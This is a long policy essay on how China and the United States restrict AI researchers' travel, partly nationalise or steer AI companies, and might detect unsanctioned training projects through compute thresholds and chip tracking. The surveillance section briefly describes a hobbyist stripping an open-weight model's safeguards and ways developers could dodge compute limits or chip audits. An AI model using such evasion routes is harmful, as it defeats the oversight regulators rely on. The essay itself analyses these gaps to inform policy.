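On September 28, two weeks after the order took effect, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) stresses in *怕都跑去美國？* that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted expert's family faced the same rule. Newspapers in several countries carried the story, but all relied on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

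Order 841 does not mention approvals for relatives, and the ban in its Article 4 applies to the person who broke the rules. But a family that stays behind gives a travelling executive a strong reason to come home. China may want its experts to attend conferences and meet customers while discouraging them from staying abroad, though no official has said so.

### American controls

US travel controls apply mostly to foreigners seeking to enter the country. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the country's armed forces. Consular officers can also send visa applications in sensitive fields to Washington for security checks, which may take weeks or months.

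Policy on other students has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. That September the government put a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. The fee applied equally to Indian, Canadian and Chinese applicants, so it was a labour policy that affected AI companies incidentally.

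Some American rules restrict the country's own people. Holders of security clearances must report foreign travel. Since October 2022 American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, though that rule doesn't restrict travel to China. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing agents abroad. These powers fall well short of requiring AI researchers at private companies to get permission for personal trips abroad.

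China's curbs stop its own citizens from leaving, while America's mostly stop foreigners from entering or from joining particular projects. The effects on talent are similar, because a Chinese researcher whom Beijing keeps at home or Washington turns away can end up working for a Chinese company. China has also tried to attract foreigners, and in October 2025 it introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers who don't yet have a job offer.

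Taiwan, a democracy, also requires people who work on certain government-funded core technologies to get permission before visiting mainland China. Its rule is public and covers only mainland China, whereas nobody outside the Chinese government knows who is on Beijing's list.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known statistics come from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It traced researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

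| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2022, 38 per cent of AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. America therefore depends on foreign-trained researchers far more than China does, so visa limits threaten more of its workforce. However, these figures are several years old, use the place of a first degree as a proxy for nationality, and miss people whose companies don't let them publish.

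China's share of working researchers more than doubled before the approvals began, so the country was already keeping many more of its people without them. A study of DeepSeek by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, supports this. Of the 201 DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace, more than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had at some point been at an American institution. American visa limits could not have prevented DeepSeek's success, and China would not have needed an exit ban to keep many of the company's staff.

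Chinese AI researchers who settle in America tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. The first departure is therefore the important one for Beijing, because few researchers who build a career in America choose to return.

### What the China Initiative did

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying that prosecuted many academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding. Several cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022 after critics accused it of ethnic bias.

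Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the China Initiative ended. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving does not mean that someone will leave. But related research using publication records found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and Chinese recruitment overlapped with the Initiative, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to it. Carnegie's figures suggest that leading AI researchers were less likely to leave than the survey implied.

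The Initiative changed scientists' plans by making them fear investigation, though it didn't ban anyone from travelling. China's approvals could have a similar effect on people who are not yet on the list.

### Scientists whom governments kept

In the 1940s the Chinese engineer Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and he tried to return to China. They kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 they let him leave during negotiations over American prisoners in China. Qian later led China's missile programme, which launched its first ballistic missile in 1960.

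People usually, and rightly, cite Qian's case as a warning against driving talent away, but it is also an example of a failed exit ban. Particular rocket designs became obsolete during the five years, but Qian could still organise a programme and train other engineers.

The Soviet Union got work out of a scientist it refused to release, but keeping him in the country did not guarantee the work it wanted most. Pyotr Kapitsa had spent 13 years in Cambridge when Soviet officials stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. They built him an institute in Moscow, where he discovered superfluidity, the frictionless flow of very cold liquid helium, and he later won a Nobel Prize for his work. But he fell out with the head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, left it and lost his institute.

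The Soviet Union also built closed cities for nuclear weapons work. The government removed Sarov from maps, posted guards to control who came and went, and gave residents better food and housing than most Soviet citizens had. Few secrets seem to have left with emigrants, but the country let hardly any of its citizens emigrate. The wartime American laboratory at Los Alamos also censored mail and limited travel, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb secrets to a Soviet courier in nearby Santa Fe. Such controls can keep researchers from moving abroad without stopping one who is willing to spy.

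### Whether exit bans make sense

An exit ban protects a country's AI lead only if officials know whom to keep. A project's leaders are fairly easy to identify because their colleagues know who they are. But hundreds of less famous engineers also have useful know-how, and a list long enough to include them would restrict many people who know nothing a rival wants.

The knowledge must also be secret and current. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models and often describe their methods, so foreigners can learn a good deal without recruiting anyone. What remains secret loses value quickly. If it loses half its value every six months, a researcher who stays for a year after leaving a project carries away only a quarter of the original value. A one-year wait would then achieve most of what an indefinite ban could. Google DeepMind reportedly imposes a similar wait on some British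 staff, whose contracts stop them from joining a competitor for up to a year. Qian's general ability would not fade this way, but a government that kept people from leaving because of their general ability would have to do so for life.

Travel controls also don't stop knowledge from leaving a country by other means. A researcher can explain a technique over a video call, and the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied secret files while working in the United States. Collins's study of laser builders suggests that practical skill is harder to pass on at a distance, because people acquire it by working together. Exit bans therefore make more sense for preventing emigration than for preventing a week at a conference, though a traveller on a short trip may not come back.

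Finally, the ban must not drive away more talent than it keeps. Bloomberg's report raises the possibility that ambitious engineers will go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials notice them, and heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also suggests the curbs could backfire. East Germans hurried to leave when they expected their border to close. About 30,000 left in July 1961, the month before the government built the Berlin Wall.

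Suppose 1,000 promising students graduate each year, 50 of them will become important enough to restrict, and 5 of those 50 would emigrate without a travel ban. The ban keeps those 5. If fear of it makes an extra 2 per cent of graduates leave before it applies to them, the country loses 20 people. If those 20 were typical, one would have become important, and the ban would produce a net gain of four important researchers. But the most gifted graduates have the best offers abroad, so the share may be higher. If it were one in four, the country would lose 5 important researchers, as many as the ban keeps. The ban would still protect some secrets, because new graduates know far fewer than senior staff.

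No published data yet show whether Chinese graduates are leaving earlier. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, and the growth in China's share of researchers before 2022 supports his view. There is a reasonable case for barring a named person who knows recent secrets from leaving for a fixed period, but a poor one for imposing bans with no end date on a growing, unpublished list of people.

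### The right to leave

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on states that join. Those states may restrict it only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by the covenant's articles but must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

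In 1999, the UN committee that oversees the covenant said that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. Any restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive one that would work. A short ban on someone about to take stolen weights to a rival might pass that test. A permanent rule that everyone officials consider important must get approval to leave almost certainly would not, and extending it to their children would be even harder to justify.

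The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a passport to a former rocket engineer because of secrets he had learned at work. The court ruled against Russia, partly because he could have passed on those secrets without going abroad. Its judgments do not bind China, but a travel ban on an AI researcher has the same weakness, because a researcher with an internet connection could send secrets abroad without leaving the country.

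International law restricts America's main controls much less, because it gives foreigners no general right to enter another country. A government can refuse entry to a talented student for a poor reason without breaking a treaty, even if the student then goes to work for its rival.

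## Nationalisation of AI companies

Even if a government stops its AI researchers from leaving the country, their employers still decide what they build and who may use it. Nationalisation moves some of those decisions to the state. An owner has several rights, and a government can take them one at a time, although people usually understand nationalisation to mean that the state becomes the owner.

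| Right | What its holder decides | Who held it in the United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who sits on the board, and whether to sell the company | Private shareholders |
| Profit | What happens to the money | Private shareholders |
| Custody of the weights | Where the model sits and who can copy it | The developer and its cloud providers |
| Choice of research | What to work on next | The developer, though the NSA reportedly asked for a pause in one field |
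| Release | When a model comes out and who gets it first | The developer, usually after the government has had an early look |
| Permitted use | What customers may do with the model | The developer, by contract, over the Pentagon's objections |

In hard nationalisation, the state takes ownership of an AI company or its main assets. In soft nationalisation, the company stays private, but the state gains a decisive say over its security, access, release or use. A government that tests a model and gives its opinion has influence over the release, but only one that can stop the release has a decisive say.

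A state can also own part of an AI company without controlling it. If it held half the company in non-voting shares, it would get half the profits but couldn't stop the release of a dangerous model. Another state with a veto over releases could stop it without owning any shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* therefore treats nationalisation as a question of who has custody, access and the final decision on release, with formal seizure as the most extreme form.

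### From reporting duties to seizure

| Measure | What the state gains | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Information | President Biden's 2023 order on large training runs |
| Early access | Information and a chance to object | The June 2026 executive order |
| Pressure as a customer | Perhaps a say over use | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Licence | A veto over some users' access | The June 2026 export directive |
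| Minority stake | Some of the profit, perhaps some votes | Intel, 2025 |
| Golden share | A veto with little or no ownership | US Steel, 2025 |
| Priority order | First call on what a company makes | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 |
| Temporary seizure | Control, while the owners keep their title | American railways, 1917–1920 |
| Full ownership | All six rights | American nuclear production from 1947 |

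The Cairo Review expects the United States to move along this range in stages. The government would first demand information, then require its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draw companies into classified work in secure facilities. It would take over companies only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model with alarming abilities, a big advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a company's models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

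The Cairo Review describes soft nationalisation as "already underway" in America. A stricter test is whether the government has a decisive say over AI companies. The public evidence for that is thinner, because most American measures up to December 2026 were voluntary, temporary or partly blocked by a court.

### What American law allows

Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI company, so a president who wanted to take one over quickly would have to apply existing laws beyond their intended purposes.

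The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. A priority order might secure computing time or access to an existing model. It is poorly suited to making a company build a different model, because the act's rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

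A less familiar law from 1948 does allow the president to take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses certain orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A chatbot that millions of civilians use would be hard to classify as such a good, though a purely military version might qualify.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property and block deals in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use the act to stop a Gulf investment fund from buying into an American AI company. The act gives the president little power over an American company's dealings with other Americans, and freezing property doesn't make the government its owner. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that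 the justices would not interpret it as letting the president run companies.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Thousands of these orders are in force. They mostly apply to inventions that someone has tried to patent, but AI developers protect their best training methods by keeping them secret.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further. It gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and the plants that produced it. It also made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", as lawyers call it, meaning secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. From 1954, Congress let private companies run reactors under licence. The act shows that the United States can nationalise an entire technology, but doing so required a vote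 in Congress, and there was hardly any private industry to buy out.

A president who acted without Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied what became the usual test, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

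A seizure of an AI company would probably fall into the uncertain middle category. Judges might be more lenient in a real emergency, although Truman lost his case during the Korean War. Even a lawful takeover would be expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

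These obstacles matter less the more frightened a government is. Congress can pass a law in days when most of its members want to, and it could pass one that explicitly covers AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic had already put Claude on classified networks and loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth told his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts, according to the court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February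 26.

Amodei wrote that day that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its limits. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the other that it was essential to them. The government carried out only the first threat. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that military contractors could not do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that the company was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days.

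Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) quotes her ruling that invoking national security does not give officials "a blank check to punish and retaliate" against people who criticise them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but noted that it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which officials would hardly have done if they feared sabotage. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

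The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation.

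The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including contractors' use of it there, but Lin had blocked the wider boycott. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said it would probably take the case. Since 2018, the full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

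The Pentagon makes a serious democratic argument that voters elect a president and Congress decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, so it seems odd for a software supplier to add its own prohibitions. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law changes slowly. For example, American agencies can lawfully buy a good deal of commercial data about citizens without a warrant, which matters more now that AI models can process more of it than people had time to read.

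Neither argument explains the wider boycott, which makes sense mainly as pressure on Anthropic and a warning to its competitors. The boycott did not change Anthropic's terms, but the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Another developer might well give in under similar pressure.

### Early access before release

On May 5, 2026 the government announced voluntary agreements that gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, access to several developers' models before release (EY, an accounting firm). Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on the subject on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

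He signed a narrower version on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

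Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reports that OpenAI quickly agreed to take part. Officials finished the detailed framework by August 3 but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on September 10. The large companies had read it, but most developers of open-source models had not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it published. Small developers can't prepare for tests they have never seen, and nobody can challenge a secret rule in court until it has harmed them.

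VandeHei (2026) claims in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the system is less voluntary than it looks. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government already has a decisive say over some releases, and soft nationalisation had reached America's leading developers by December 2026. However, his article names neither the models nor the officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company obeyed an order or agreed with a warning.

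The clearest test would be a company that refused to take part, but no such case is public. Any developer considering refusal would have to think about its own hopes of government contracts and what the export directive did to Anthropic.

In September, the administration also reached a voluntary accord with six AI companies on their internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord left the companies privately owned.

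### Public shares in AI companies

Some politicians also want the government to share in AI companies' wealth. In summer 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to claim 50 per cent of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers, and to pay every American a yearly sum from it. A few weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly offered the administration a plan for a public stake (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). Trump had shown interest in such stakes in June, and his government had already taken about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

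Left-wing calls to nationalise technology companies predate ChatGPT. In 2017 the writer Nick Srnicek argued in the *Guardian* for nationalising Google, Facebook and Amazon, because data and network effects tend to turn digital platforms into monopolies. Supporters of nationalising AI companies can add that the companies trained their models on text and pictures made by the public, and that public money paid for much of the early research.

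The payments might be modest at first. If a public fund held $1 trillion of AI shares and paid out 4 per cent a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $118. The payments would grow if AI companies came to earn a large part of the country's income, the future that worries Sanders most.

Free-market opponents object that a government will favour a company it partly owns over competitors, and that politicians will use their board votes to save jobs in their own districts. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called the Intel purchase a step toward socialism, while Sanders supported it. A large public stake could also weaken the government's own safety testing, because a government that profits from a model has a reason to approve its release.

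A government stake is hard nationalisation if it is large enough, but it may do little for security. Sanders's bill aims mainly at profit, while officials who fear Chinese spies care about custody of the model weights. Owning 50 per cent of the shares would not make the weights any safer. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill is closer to those officials' concerns. The Cairo Review reports that the bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and takes this as an early sign of contingency planning.

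### The request to pause cryptography research

On December 3, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and to leave any more of it to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on people familiar with the matter. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had done so. He said one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

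In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies neither confirmed nor denied a request and announced no pause. They said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods. But they argued that the research gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

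On December 8 the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement does not rule out a request about one narrow field, so the two accounts can both be true.

No law clearly gives the agency power to order such a pause. "Born secret" rules cover only nuclear information, secrecy orders apply mostly to patent applications, and the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The agency had similar trouble restricting the work of university cryptographers. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a cipher device that the computer scientist George Davida had tried to patent, then withdrew the order after protests. The NSA later persuaded some researchers to send it their papers before publication, but this was voluntary, and public research on codes kept growing.

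The companies had their own reasons to keep quiet in 2026, since publishing an attack could have exposed their customers and their own systems, so their silence is weak evidence of state control. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the NSA stopped a company from publishing a result it wanted to publish.

### How China steers its companies

China's government has much more power over private companies, so it has less need to own them. It exerts this power over AI companies mainly through the things they can't do without.

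Since August 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. Officials had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. The Chinese government thus already has the control over public release that the US government approached in 2026 through voluntary access and an export order.

The Chinese government also has influence over AI companies through procurement and compute. State-owned companies are huge customers for AI, and the agency that supervises them has told the largest to invest in compute and support the use of AI across industry. The current five-year plan covers public purchases and leasing of computing power, and a national system to monitor and allocate it. American export controls increase this influence by making advanced chips scarce, which leaves a developer with few other suppliers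 if it displeases the officials who allocate them.

The Communist Party also has people inside companies. Party rules require a branch wherever three or more members work, and the state sometimes buys a small "golden share" that carries a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed a director. Where these methods are too slow, Beijing can act against individuals, as it did when it stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country.

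Nationalising a leading Chinese AI developer could destroy what makes it useful. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese companies need gifted engineers, foreign users and the freedom to experiment, and that a state laboratory might lose all of these even if it had priority access to chips. A 2025 Chinese law promises support for private companies, and official plans emphasise attracting talent. Beijing would therefore probably try other steps first, such as tighter licences and compulsory access for the state. The UK government's "Take-Off" scenario, in which China fully nationalises its AI sector, skips these steps.

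Events that could change this include a crisis over Taiwan, a vital company resisting orders, and an American leap in capability while China still relies on companies with their own priorities. The United States could face a similar trigger if China leapt ahead, so each country's progress could push the other to take over its own AI industry.

Each government also tends to see the other's soft controls as proof of a military programme. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as evidence that Washington won't let a private company's values limit a strategic technology. American analysts often describe Chinese companies as nationalised in all but name. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, though outsiders would have trouble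 detecting such work.

### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, but did not expect the government to seize the companies by force. He thought developers might join more or less voluntarily, on terms like those between the Pentagon and aircraft makers. By December 2026 the security agencies had taken a close interest in unreleased models, as he predicted, but no such project had been announced and development had not moved into government hands.

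The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails first on funding. The state paid for the whole project and was its only customer, so it had no shareholders to compensate and no users to disappoint. Private investors pay for frontier AI, and most buyers are civilians. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Even if spent in a single year, that would be less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year by February 2026. A customer that small can't simply set the terms, which helps explain why the government turned to threats.

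The second difference is that businesses already use AI to write software and answer customers' complaints, while uranium had no such everyday role in 1942. If a government moved an AI company's chips and staff to secret work, many businesses would lose a tool they rely on, and the income that pays for new data centres would shrink.

The state ran less of the Manhattan Project than people tend to think. Private organisations did much of the work, while the army controlled security and goals. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. A modern government could control AI companies' security and goals in the same way without buying their shares.

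If a developer stopped releasing its strongest models to the market, using them internally and selling them only to the government, it would look much more like a weapons contractor.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single state-run project first argue that it would be more secure. A company's guards and background checks may stop criminals, but a determined foreign intelligence service is much harder to keep out. A state can vet staff, watch for foreign agents and put the servers on a military base. But states have a mixed record of keeping secrets. Klaus Fuchs spied inside Los Alamos, and in 2017 criminals and foreign states used hacking tools that had leaked from the NSA. A state project would probably protect model weights better than most companies do today, but it would also be the most attractive target in the world.

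A merger would also end the race between domestic companies. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, having fewer teams usually reduces the risk if the enmity between them stays the same. But two national projects might be much more hostile to each other than five companies whose engineers socialise and move between them, and in the model greater enmity increases the risk. The merger therefore helps only if having fewer teams reduces the risk by more than the greater enmity increases it.

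The third argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. This gives the public some control over an open programme, but a secret one can escape most of it. When Senator Truman's committee began asking about the Manhattan Project's spending, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman did not learn the project's purpose until after he had become president. A national AI project could give selected members of Congress full access from the start, but someone would have to insist on this despite the pressure to move quickly.

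Opponents worry most about the concentration of power. Seizing control of a country has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse, and advanced AI could replace them. A single project would put the strongest AI under the same leaders who command the army and the police. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 that a single Western project would probably be a mistake, mainly for this reason. Supporters answer that a company with superintelligence could seize power too, and with fewer constitutional limits. But if there were several companies, competitors would notice such an attempt, and the government could still use the police to stop it.

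A state project could also lose the people and money that make American AI strong. Work on classified systems usually requires American citizenship, which could exclude many of the foreign-trained researchers American AI depends on. Investors would be reluctant to fund data centres that the government might take. Public money could replace theirs, and some engineers would join out of patriotism, as physicists did in the 1940s. But those physicists were motivated by a war with Germany, and foreigners without a clearance could not join even if they wanted to.

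A rival would see the project as an attempt at domination. Under MAIM, the project would be an ideal target for sabotage, since stopping one organisation would stop the whole country's progress. Several private projects would be harder to stop and therefore harder to deter. The objection is therefore strongest for people who doubt MAIM would keep the peace.

Whether a single national AI project is riskier than several separate ones depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each of five independent projects has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so a single state project would be safer as long as its own risk was lower than that. Now suppose each project has a 50 per cent chance of discovering how to detect hidden aims in a model, and shares what it finds. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 97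 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single project. Real projects copy each other's methods, so both differences would be smaller in practice. People who think any careless developer could end the world tend to prefer one project, while people who think nobody yet knows how to make AI safe have better reason to want several.

A government could get some of the benefits of nationalisation while leaving the companies private. It could guard their model weights with its own security staff and set a single pace of development for all of them by law, which would slow the domestic race without giving one organisation all the power. Spies would still have several targets, and the government would still have several groups of executives to supervise. These measures would also fail if somebody built a dangerous model outside the supervised companies.

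## Surveillance to find and stop unsanctioned projects

An unsanctioned project develops AI above some level of capability or compute without the state's authorisation. The number of people a government would have to watch to find such projects depends on where it sets that level and what it measures.

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which AI projects to regulate, because anyone can estimate it before training starts, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. President Biden's 2023 reporting order applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure to decide which developers must follow its safety and reporting rules. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission. China's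 registration rules instead apply when a company offers a service to the public.

None of these rules requires permission to train a model. In December 2026 an American company could therefore break a reporting rule or a contract, but it could hardly run an unsanctioned project in the strict sense.

### Four cases

Suppose a government did require permission above 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

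| Case | Compute used | Above 10²⁶? | Above a capability limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company secretly trains a frontier model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably |
| A university group uses 500 chips for 60 days | About 10²⁴ | No | Perhaps |
| A hobbyist removes an open-weight model's safeguards with 8 chips in a day | About 3 × 10²⁰ | No | Yes, if the original model was |
| A rival state trains a model at a hidden site | 10²⁶ or more | Yes | Probably |

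Compute thresholds are best suited to the case of the company, though it could try to evade one by stopping training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, calling the model finished and starting a "new" project from its weights. California's law makes this harder by counting later training as well as the original run.

The university group complies with the compute rule even if it finds a method so good that its model becomes dangerous. A capability limit would cover that model, but the group could not know in advance which experiments would cross the limit. It would have to ask permission for many experiments that turned out to be harmless, or risk breaking the law unintentionally.

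The compute rule fails completely in the hobbyist's case. The alteration takes less than a three-hundred-thousandth of the threshold, yet the result has nearly all the abilities of the original model and fewer restraints. If the government also counted the original developer's compute, every small adjustment to a large open model would need a permit. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which exempts the hobbyist along with ordinary users.

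A rival state's site has its own government's approval, so it can be called "unsanctioned" only if the two states have agreed on limits. Without an agreement, finding the site is espionage, and stopping it is sabotage or war rather than law enforcement.

### How a government could find a project

A chip registry starts at the factory, where the maker gives each chip a serial number and a secret key. The seller records the buyer and the intended location, and later owners report resales. Inspectors can then compare the chips in a building with the registry. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inventories of this kind, along with proof that owners have scrapped obsolete chips.

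Location checks would monitor chips between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Beijing. A chip can appear more distant by delaying its reply, but it cannot appear closer unless someone extracts its key. The check does not show what the chip is computing.

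The Chip Security Act would bring some of this into American law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and the department could choose location checks, periodic audits or other methods. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move incriminating chips out first, and that the bill makes a central record of chip locations optional. The bill also covers only exported chips, so its tracking requirement would not apply to a secret project inside the United States.

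The trade association for American chipmakers called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December 8 the House had added the tracking bill to its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

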